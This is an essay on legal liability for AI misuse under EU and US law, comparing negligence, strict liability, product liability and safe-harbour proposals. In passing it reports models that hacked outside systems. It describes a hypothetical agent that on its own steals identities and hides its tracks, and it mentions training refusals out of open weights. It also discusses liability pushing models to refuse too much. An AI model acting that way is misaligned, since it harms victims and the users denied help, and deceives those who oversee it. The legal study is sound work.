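Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's four tiers: prohibited uses, tightly regulated high-risk uses, limited-risk uses that mostly require disclosure, and everything else. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, mark exams or judge loan applications.

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and its terms forbid using it to decide whom to dismiss. A manager who has to cut staff may well try it anyway. Under Article 9 of the Act, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reproduces, the firm must estimate the risks of both the intended use and such foreseeable misuse. It must then remove or reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible, for example by making the software reject the records of current employees. It must also control the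 risks it cannot remove and give its customers information and training. The instructions must describe foreseeable misuse that could cause harm. Putting design ahead of warnings resembles the Texas Supreme Court's reasoning about the exploding tyre in *Martinez*.

One of the Act's recitals, which explain the articles but are not binding by themselves, repeats that providers must deal with known and reasonably foreseeable risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). It adds that providers need not give a high-risk system extra training to address foreseeable misuse, but encourages them to consider doing so. This is a large concession for language models, because training a model to refuse is one of the main ways to make it safer.

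An image editor and a companion chatbot would not normally be on the high-risk list, so these duties would not apply to them. The Act also does not give victims a right to compensation, and regulators enforce it with fines. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

### General-purpose models and the 2026 amendments

Under the EU AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose AI model must document it, including its acceptable use policy, for regulators and for firms that build on the model. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the provider must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the systemic risks it finds, and report serious incidents.

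A voluntary code of practice, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 10 July 2025, helps providers show that they comply. It singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. A developer therefore has to consider whether its model could help somebody make a pathogen. One customer's fake nude of a colleague is too small in scale to be a systemic risk, though several million such images in a fortnight might be one.

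A usage policy may protect a company more under the EU AI Act than in an American injury suit. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* sets out the argument that a general-purpose system has no specific intended use, so a business that uses one for hiring should bear most of the high-risk duties. Regulators might reply that a provider whose policy lists hiring as an acceptable use has acknowledged hiring as part of the system's purpose. A cautious provider would therefore forbid hiring in its terms, even if it expected users to ignore the ban.

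The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which negotiators agreed on in May. It delayed most duties for high-risk AI, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate. The amendments largely kept the duties of general-purpose model providers, which had begun in August 2025.

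The package also added a prohibition after the scandal over Grok's undressing of real people. Under the May agreement, companies may not sell AI systems in the EU for making sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or for making child sexual abuse material. They also may not sell a system that lacks reasonable safeguards against producing such images. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The safeguards requirement is in effect a rule against one kind of foreseeable misuse, and it would cover the imaginary editor even though the company's terms forbid sexual images. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

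### The new Product Liability Directive

Victims in the EU who want compensation will have to rely mainly on product liability and other national law. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software. The new directive treats software as a product even when a company supplies it as an online service, which settles a question that still divides American judges. According to the recital in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, AI providers count as manufacturers, but information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book.

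That exclusion recalls the mushroom encyclopedia case. The EU's top court decided a similar case, *VI v. Krone-Verlag* (2021), under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company will probably cite this ruling when someone sues over an answer, and the injured person will reply that her claim is about the software that produced the answer.

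A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The Commission's 2022 draft, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), referred to "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse", but the final article omits "and misuse". A recital still includes misuse in foreseeable use if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration or behaviour that can be expected from children. The recital adds that a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe simply by listing every possible danger.

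The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the court may accept proof that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

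If the twelve-year-old who injured herself after using an adults-only companion chatbot lived in Lyon, and the company launched the service in 2027, she could claim under the directive for her physical injury and for any medically recognised psychological harm, such as diagnosed depression. The company's terms forbade her use, but a child lying about her age is the sort of behaviour the recital describes. She could ask for the chat records and the company's tests of its age checks. The terms could not exclude the company's liability, although a court could reduce her award if she was also at fault. The weakest point in her case would be the rule that information is not a product, so her lawyer would do well to focus on the missing age check and the failure to react to what she typed.

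The colleague in the image-editor example would have a weaker claim. The directive does not compensate humiliation or loss of privacy alone, so she would need to show a recognised psychological illness. The company could also argue that deliberate cruelty is unreasonable misuse, even if it was predictable. She could answer that under the directive a third party's contribution does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, but she would first have to prove the defect. No court has yet interpreted the recital.

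The directive took effect in December 2024 and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to change their own laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The new rules cover products that companies put on the market after that 2026 date, and the 1985 rules still govern earlier ones. A chatbot from 2025 might come under the new rules after an update large enough to count as a substantial modification.

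A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so each country must put it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. A victim there might have to sue under the old rules and then claim damages from the state for the delay.

### The AI LEAD Act

The United States has no comparable federal law. The closest proposal is the AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. The bill, as printed in the Congressional Record (2025), would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. One ground for suing would be that a system was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

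The bill defines harm much more broadly than either American negligence law or the European directive. It includes damage to reputation, financial loss and emotional distress, so the colleague would no longer need a physical injury or a psychiatric diagnosis. This broader definition might help victims of fake nudes more than the bill's provisions on misuse.

The bill's rules on design mostly follow the Third Restatement, but the plaintiff would not have to show a reasonable alternative design if the actual one was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law-firm commentary, notes that the bill never expressly defines that phrase. An editing tool with a "remove clothing" button seems a good candidate. The bill also leaves unclear whether someone suing in strict liability has to satisfy the alternative-design rule, which refers to claims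 that the developer was careless.

The bill's rules on warnings are also close to the Restatement's, except that they presume that a risk is not open and obvious to a user under eighteen. In a case like *Raine*, OpenAI would have to show that the danger of confiding in a chatbot for months was obvious to a sixteen-year-old.

The bill also treats anyone who uses an AI system, even only for himself, as a "deployer". A deployer who intentionally misuses a system "contrary to its intended use" is liable as though he had developed it. Terms that state an intended use would therefore help the colleague sue the customer, but they would not release the company, since the bill lets her sue both. If a developer specifies no intended use, courts would infer one from its target market and method of distribution.

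The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* summarises a bill that would stop companies from using their terms to waive users' rights, unreasonably limit liability or rule out a court or procedure. In a suit under the bill, X's clause sending its users to a Texas court would probably be unenforceable, as would a clause requiring arbitration. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before its enactment, as long as the victim sued after enactment and within the time limit, normally four years from discovering the harm.

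The last action BillTrack50 (2025) lists for the AI LEAD Act is its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. A Homeland Security subcommittee that Hawley chairs held a hearing on 30 September 2026. Some accounts, including Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, could leave the impression that senators acted on AI liability that day, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes no vote.

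After several companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, Hawley used the hearing to promote a different bill he had not yet introduced. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it would be harder to prove than the carelessness or defect that the AI LEAD Act requires. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state tort law is flexible enough to hold AI companies accountable, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

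### Which measures are law

In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* calls it draft legislation. Two other federal measures concern fake sexual images, and both target the user or the platform rather than the company that made the tool. The Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025 according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people who knowingly make, request or share the images, but it had passed only the Senate as of the tracker's August edition.

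| Measure | Status | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Federal law since May 2025 | People who publish intimate images, and platforms that host them |
| DEFIANCE Act | Passed the Senate in January 2026 | People who make, request or share fake sexual images |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill in committee | Developers, and users who misuse AI on purpose |
| Hawley's bill on AI hacking | Announced in September 2026 | Reckless developers and users |
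| CLAIM Act | Draft from October 2026 | Developers |
| California's rule on AI autonomy | State law since January 2026 | Anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI |
| Minnesota's ban on undressing tools | State law since August 2026 | Companies that offer the tools |

State legislators are also considering general rules. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, closely follows the AI LEAD Act on design, warnings and deliberate misuse by users.

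### What California and Minnesota enacted

California's Assembly Bill 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could not escape the *Raine* suit by arguing that ChatGPT had acted on its own. That defence was never very promising, because a chatbot cannot pay damages. The statute creates no new claim, and it expressly lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and blame other people, so OpenAI can still argue that Adam misused ChatGPT.

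California has a more specific law on companion chatbots. Since January 2026, it has required operators to keep a protocol for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue. The requirement applies whether or not a user's self-harm counts as misuse.

Minnesota's law is the most direct response to a forbidden but predictable use. According to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*, anyone who controls a website, app or other service "must not allow a user" to use it to nudify an image or video. The law also bans advertising such a service. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* calls it the first state law to ban the technology outright, although Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of undressing services.

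A person shown in an image can sue for up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, according to the Minnesota House Research Department's *Chapter 72* (2026). The colleague would have a much easier claim under this law than in negligence, because she would not need to prove what the company foresaw. The company could hardly defend itself by saying its terms forbade the picture, because liability depends on whether the service allowed it.

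xAI filed its free speech challenge shortly before the law took effect on 1 August. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, first at the end of July (Moon (2026), in *Judge refuses xAI's request to stop a Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps*) and again on 4 September. He thought xAI had waited too long to sue. The state can meanwhile impose fines, and MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) adds that xAI had said it would suspend features for Minnesota users to avoid them. KDHL's *AI Company Fails in Challenge to Minnesota ‘Nudification’ Law* reports that the company is appealing.

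### A targeted ban or a general standard

A targeted ban is easier for engineers to follow. The Minnesota law specifies what a product must not do, whereas the AI LEAD Act's standard is only that the product be reasonably safe when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Even a targeted ban leaves some doubt about what it covers. An earlier version of the Minnesota bill, published by the Minnesota Legislature, defined nudifying as making an image show an intimate part that the original did not. Under that wording, lawyers could argue over whether the ban covered many of Grok's bikini pictures.

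But the ban is narrow. It does not cover a cloned voice that tricks someone into sending money, or a chatbot that encourages a delusion. Legislators usually learn about a misuse after it has harmed people, and Minnesota's law took effect seven months after the worst two weeks of image misuse on Grok. A general standard would have applied from the first picture, but a court might need years to decide what it required.

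A statute's effect on lawful uses depends mainly on whether it accepts a reasonable effort to prevent misuse. The Minnesota summary refers to the user's technical or artistic skill, which suggests that legislators wanted to spare ordinary photo-editing software. But the main prohibition has no stated exception for a company whose filter occasionally fails. In the earlier invented example, the clothing filter let through 200 abusive requests a day. If one in fifty of those users lived in Minnesota, the company would face four violations a day and penalties of up to $2 million. It might sensibly stop editing pictures of real people in Minnesota altogether, ending all the lawful edits there to prevent the few abusive ones that the filter misses. A negligence or risk-utility test would accept the filter if no reasonable alternative did better.

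The EU's new prohibition combines the two approaches. It names the harm, so companies know what to prevent, but it requires only reasonable safeguards for tools with other purposes. This looks like the better design for undressing tools, because it avoids the all-or-nothing choice that Minnesota's law gives a company with a good but imperfect filter. But somebody still has to decide which safeguards are reasonable, and both laws leave a need for a general rule to cover misuse that legislators haven't named.

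### Can Congress override the states?

Congress can preempt, or override, state law, but it has not passed a general preemption law for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again that November. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

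In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a House draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the preemption as covering laws related to AI development. In September, Senate negotiators discussed giving AI companies a federal duty of care. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) adds that the Senate draft would override state AI laws.

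A duty of care a company owes to the commerce secretary would not by itself compensate injured people, and whether they could still sue under state law would depend on the wording of the preemption clause. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a statute blocking additional state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked ordinary negligence and strict liability claims over a device that regulators had approved. A loosely worded AI law could also block suits like *Raine*. The AI LEAD Act avoids this problem by overriding only state laws that conflict with it and letting states give stronger protection.

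CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported in September that AI legislation was stalled in Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks a federal standard has become more likely but the patchwork of state laws will remain for now. Until Congress acts, the Minnesota and California statutes apply alongside ordinary state tort law, unless a court strikes one of them down.

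## Should these doctrines be extended to general-purpose AI?

Judges can apply the existing rules to a badly designed feature without much trouble. Applying them to the general-purpose model underneath is harder, because the model can do thousands of things its developer never had in mind. Scholars' proposals range from near-immunity for the model's developer to liability however careful the developer was.

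Three cases show the differences. In the first, Ramakrishnan's example, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a stranger's crypto wallet. In the second, the company behind the imaginary image editor advertises it with a photo of a clothed woman next to an edited picture of her in her underwear, and a customer uses the editor to make the same kind of picture. In the third, a developer trains a model to refuse to help with hacking, then publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. A criminal trains the model to stop refusing and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient dies while an ambulance looks for another hospital.

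### Should the makers of base models be exempt?

Ng would hold the editor company responsible in the second case and the developer of the base model responsible in none of the three. He has compared such a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The comparison fits the programming tutor, since good teaching is useful whoever the pupil is. It fits a model that runs on the developer's own servers much less well, because that developer receives every request and can train the model to refuse some of them, while a motor maker has no way to stop its motor from working in a bomb.

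A company that makes only the motor for a product is still liable if the motor is defective. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) applies the same reasoning to base models. It quotes the California Supreme Court's view that the supplier of a component may be the only business an injured person can realistically sue, and may be in the best position to make the product safe. If the editor company is a two-person business with few assets, both points apply to the developer that licensed it the model.

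In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (2023), the AI researcher John Wentworth responds to a commenter who said that making products robust to misuse is not the manufacturer's job. He describes an aeroplane with identical, side-by-side levers for the flaps and the landing gear. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by mistake. Blaming them achieved nothing, but adding a small rubber wheel to one lever solved the problem. Wentworth applies the same reasoning to deliberate misuse, because if enough people have a product, some will certainly abuse it.

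The pilots' story is convincing about mistakes, but extending it to crimes takes more argument. The pilots wanted to land safely, so the rubber wheel helped them, and it cost almost nothing. A thief will try to get around an AI's safeguards, which also block some honest customers' requests. Wentworth accepts that preventing misuse is not always worthwhile, so the question is again whether a particular safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

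*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from tort claims over their users' misuse if they are certified as meeting a heightened standard of care. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify them. Joining would be voluntary, and several bodies could compete on cost and technical standards. The protection would not extend to consumer-protection law, so the states suing OpenAI over its safety promises could presumably still do so.

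Under this safe harbour, a company would know in advance what it has to do, whereas it may otherwise learn this from a jury years afterwards. But if a certified developer had released the hacking model, the patient's family could sue only the criminal. Certifiers that compete for developers' business also have a reason to be lenient, so Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. A weaker version might keep most of the benefit by treating certification as evidence of reasonable care that a victim could rebut.

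### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that negligence law is too narrow. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to check, similarly, whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all. He also points out that strangers who get hurt, unlike customers, can't put pressure on the company by switching to a competitor. He therefore favours strict liability, at least for some harms.

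Strict liability need not stop anyone from selling AI. Wentworth gives the example of a steam railway whose sparks sometimes set fire to a farmer's crops. A ban on trains would be foolish if trains are worth more than the crops. A railway that has to pay for the fires can decide whether to buy better equipment or pay the farmer and keep running.

Ramakrishnan thinks a general rule of this kind gives results that hardly any court would accept, such as making the programming tutor's developer repay the stolen money. The developer of a model that made it easier to send bulk email would be liable for malware that one customer sent with it. If a university carelessly retrained a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient suffered from a wrong diagnosis, the original developer would be liable too, even if it had no reason to doubt the university.

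His main argument is that strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, even though the company cannot collect the full value of the good it does. In an invented example, volunteers ask a model to find weaknesses in free software so that they can fix them. Each request earns the developer 2 cents and saves the software's other users 50 cents on average. One request in 100,000 comes from a thief, who steals $10,000, so the average harm is 10 cents per request. Answering therefore leaves other people 40 cents better off per request. But under strict liability the developer earns 2 cents and pays 10, so it will stop answering unless the volunteers agree to pay much more.

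A negligence rule handles this better. The developer can keep answering if doing so is reasonable. But if a check costing 1 cent per request would halve the thefts, preventing 5 cents of harm per request, leaving it out would be negligent.

Weil has proposed subsidizing the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not solve the problem, because a developer with a billion-dollar grant would still lose 8 cents on each answer. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would change its decision, and it is hard to imagine a government running one.

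This argument is strong for AI used in programming, medicine and computer security, which benefits many people who never pay the developer. It does not apply to an image editor that undresses real people, since strangers gain nothing from those pictures.

A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan links this approach to Weil and to the legal scholar Renee Henson, who defends strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI. The proposal would avoid the absurd result for the programming tutor. But courts have usually applied this kind of strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, so it does not cover gun shops. The Third Restatement also excludes activities in common use. Weil answers that training the most advanced models takes too much computing power to be common,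 though that will become less true as more developers train such models.

The rule would also need a boundary. If attacking a power grid without human help counts as an abnormally dangerous capability, a court would have to decide whether finding weaknesses in sophisticated code, or even in simple code, counts too. Ramakrishnan thinks it could do so only by asking how much danger each ability creates and whether there is a good reason to release it, which courts already ask in negligence cases. The criticism is fair, although a legislature could draw a rough line and accept some mistakes at the edges.

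Weil has helped to design a more modest rule, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent, on its own, steals people's identities through fake e-mails and covers its tracks, so the user could neither prevent nor detect the theft. The bill would let the victims recover from the developer if a human who did the same would have committed a tort. But it applies only if neither the user nor any business that modified the system intended the conduct or could have foreseen it. It would not cover any of the three cases, because each user meant to do what he did.

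Ramakrishnan also disputes the claim that courts cannot question a decision to release a model under negligence law. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks a developer would risk punitive damages if it released a dangerous model and then argued that nobody could have made it safe. He seems right that courts can question such a decision, but the AI cases have not gone far enough to settle Weil's prediction about what courts usually will do.

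### Harms too large for any company to pay

A developer cannot lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a company worth $5 billion that risks causing a $200 billion catastrophe, and gives the cost and effect of three safety programmes. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures and assume that the company must pay if the catastrophe happens.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected loss | Total cost to the company |
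|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the company does best with the basic programme. Everyone else would prefer the comprehensive one, which costs $150 million more than the advanced programme and avoids another $800 million of expected harm.

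Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the company a better incentive because extra care may free it from liability. He is partly right on his own numbers. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company could adopt it for $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million total for the basic one. But a court that weighed costs against benefits would demand the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million. A company interested only in money would therefore stay with the basic one and risk being held liable. Both rules thus fail for the largest harms, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges, though strict liability fails sooner.

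### Judging the product or the company

Sharkey prefers product liability because a court can focus on the defect instead of reconstructing what happened inside an AI company. She places AI in a long history in which cars led judges to let injured people sue manufacturers they had no contract with, and mass production led to strict liability. She thinks AI's capacity to cause harm on a massive scale justifies treating it as a product too, regardless of how courts eventually treat the older distinction between products and services.

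Product liability, however, covers only products that a business sells or otherwise distributes. Ramakrishnan lists harms it would not cover, including misuse of a model that someone stole from a careless developer, and harm from a model that a company uses only internally. A developer that gives its weights away with no commercial motive would probably not be covered either. If the rule were extended to that developer, a hobbyist who downloaded a defective model and put it in a free app could be liable alongside the company that made it, because product liability normally applies to everyone in the chain of distribution. Negligence law applies to all of these parties but requires only reasonable care from each.

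Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (forthcoming in 2027) that different uses and harms need different rules, drawn from negligence, product liability, strict liability and legislation. They consider it unworkable to treat all AI as a product, as a service, or as immune from liability. Their approach fits the three cases, which have little in common beyond the technology. But it would leave developers with some uncertainty, since one general-purpose model could fall under several different rules.

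Ramakrishnan would bring negligence closer to product liability in one respect. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself, he would let a jury infer from that behaviour alone that the developer was careless. The victim would not need an expert to explain what the developer did wrong, which matters because many of the people who understand these models work for the companies that make them, or used to. The rule might help the colleague, because a model that digitally undresses a real woman on request does something that would be seriously wrong if a human did it. It would not help the hospital patient's family, because the criminal had changed the model before it misbehaved.

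### How the proposals handle the three cases

None of these authors discusses all three cases in detail, so most of this table is inference from their general positions.

| Position | Programming tutor | Promoted image editor | Open-weight hacking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng: only applications are liable | Not liable | Editor company liable, developer not | Not liable |
| Ball: safe harbour | Protected if certified | Developer protected if certified, editor company probably not | Protected if a certifier accepts open release |
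| Ramakrishnan: negligence | Not liable merely for releasing it | Liable if careless | Liable if releasing it was careless |
| Sharkey: product liability | Probably no defect | Liable for the missing filter | Possibly liable if it knew about such changes |
| Weil and Henson: strict liability for abnormal dangers | Not liable | Ordinary rules decide | Liable if the capability counts as abnormally dangerous |

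The editor company loses under most of these proposals, because it built the specific feature and invited the abuse. Only the developer's liability is really in dispute. It should depend on whether the developer helped build the editor or knew about the advertisement, and on whether the licensed model could reasonably have included its own filter.

The programming tutor is almost as easy a case, but here the maker should not be liable. The only way to make the tutor safer would be to make it a worse teacher, and the thief could have learned the same skills from a good textbook. The result could change if he had told the model whose wallet he wanted to empty. If the model kept helping him after that, it would be assisting a particular theft, and refusing would not affect honest pupils.

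The proposals differ most over the hacking model, where the developer built in safeguards against the misuse but released the model in a form that let the criminal remove those safeguards.

### Would liability make models refuse too much?

A developer can reduce its legal risk by making its model less helpful. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask want to avoid harm, but a few want to hurt themselves. If the developer has to pay whenever one of them is hurt, it has a reason to make the model "clam up" far more often than is good for its users. It might also sell to businesses instead of the public, because the public includes more vulnerable people.

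A change to negligence would reduce this problem without removing it. Someone harmed by an answer can sue, but a parent who got no answer about a child's medicine almost never can. Juries also make mistakes, and a company has to pay its lawyers even when it wins. Ramakrishnan accepts this and suggests that judges might have to dismiss many misuse claims early by ruling that the company owed no duty. But he doesn't specify which claims they should dismiss. This is the biggest gap in his proposal, because if judges dismissed claims too readily, the result could come close to the immunity he rejects.

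But he thinks a claim should at least be possible, even if the model gave only factual information, when the developer failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of a user's distress.

Much of this argument is theoretical. Ramakrishnan predicts extra refusals from developers' incentives but does not measure them. He quotes Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models, which contrast frank help with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". The quotation shows that one developer has considered the problem, but not that lawsuits have changed its models. His best historical example is vaccines. Liability probably drove some manufacturers out of the market, and research revived after Congress shielded them. Vaccines are a good comparison in that they protect many people who never pay for them. But AI companies are investing hundreds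 of billions of dollars, which weakens the comparison, and Weil doubts that liability would deter them if the technology is as valuable as they believe.

That answer does not fully meet the objection, because a company can stay in the market and still remove a useful feature. xAI, for example, said it would suspend features for Minnesota users, but it was responding to a much harsher rule than negligence.

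Another concern is that juries will blame companies on thin evidence. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball describes a school groundskeeper who was soaked in the weedkiller Roundup when a hose broke. The packaging said to keep it off the skin. He developed cancer within months and sued Roundup's maker, Monsanto. Ball says there was almost no evidence that this much exposure causes cancer. That overstates the case, because the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified the main ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015, though other regulators disagreed. Still, juries find scientific disputes like this hard to resolve, and they may find it just as hard to decide whether a chatbot caused a suicide.

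### Can anyone foresee or insure so many uses?

A general-purpose model can be misused in so many ways that it is hard to insure, because an insurer that cannot estimate a risk will charge a great deal or refuse to cover it. Ramakrishnan compares this with *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), in which the California Supreme Court refused to hold a company liable for dangerous parts that other companies had made for use with its equipment. The court doubted that a manufacturer could insure against the unknown dangers of every product that might be used with its own.

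Insuring AI is difficult because one flaw can affect every copy of a model at once. House fires are insurable partly because they mostly happen one by one. If one flaw let thousands of criminals misuse the same model in a week, the insurer would face all the claims together.

Some misuses are easy to predict even for a general-purpose model. Judges could limit a base-model developer's duty to misuses that it knew about or that ordinary testing would have revealed. This limit would exclude unpredictable crimes but still cover most of the misuse in the current lawsuits.

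It would also make the risk easier to insure, because an insurer could check which tests the developer had run and charge developers with good safeguards less. Abraham and Sharkey treat insurance as part of the legal question, since what insurers will cover should influence how much liability is reasonable. Legal theory alone can't settle how insurers would price claims for the misuse of general-purpose models.

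### Open weights and small developers

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its control. Removing the safeguards often takes little computing power, as Ball notes, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models probably outweighed the extra risk, but warned that this could change with more capable ones. He says it is unclear how to resolve the problem.

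A criminal's tampering with a model does not automatically protect the developer. Courts have found it foreseeable that workers would disable the safety devices on machines, and it is at least as foreseeable that someone will train the refusals out of an open model. The refusals should count for little as a precaution, since the developer knows that users may remove them once the weights are published. A court would have to ask whether publishing the weights was reasonable even if some users would remove the refusals.

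Sharkey finds one route to liability in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). The U.S. Supreme Court held that a manufacturer that supplied turbines without insulation could have a duty to warn about other companies' asbestos parts that were added later. Sharkey suggests that the developer of an image generator might have to warn people or build safeguards if it learns that users are retraining the model to make sexual images of children.

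*DeVries* is a weaker analogy than it looks, because it was a maritime case and the Court limited the duty to warn to products that require the dangerous part. The turbines needed insulation, whereas no image generator needs training on abuse material. The California Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *O'Neil* on fairly similar facts.

According to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Legal Priorities Project went further and recommended strict liability for the malicious use of stolen AI systems and of openly released weights. This would at least make developers think hard before releasing weights, which they cannot undo. But it would also make the developer of a modest translation model responsible for any harm a criminal caused with an altered version. A university laboratory or a two-person company could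 not pay even one large judgment, so the rule might mean that only the richest companies release weights openly.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it lets courts weigh the benefits of openness. If powerful hacking models become common, one more open model may help defenders find and fix weaknesses more than it helps attackers, and it also lets independent researchers study its safety. He says it is an open question whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall. In the hospital case, then, a court should compare what the criminal could do with this model and what he could already do without it. A developer that published the first open model able to attack hospitals would find it hard to justify the release, while the twentieth would have a good argument that its release made no difference. That argument is troubling, though, if all twenty developers excuse their releases by pointing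 to the others.

Releasing a model openly also makes it harder to prove who caused the harm. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what a hacker asked for, but it has no such records when people run an open model themselves. A developer worried only about lawsuits might therefore choose open release even though it is riskier. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law at least counters this incentive, because a jury can count that choice against the developer.

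### The incentive not to look for risks

A developer that thinks only about its legal position may prefer not to pay for a study of how often its chatbot strengthens users' delusions. Finding no problem would give the company some reassurance, but finding one would create evidence that the chatbot causes harm and that managers knew, which can help plaintiffs win punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this disincentive especially serious for AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

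Strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence that the model caused the injury would become even more damaging to the company. Proof that managers knew of the danger could still increase the award.

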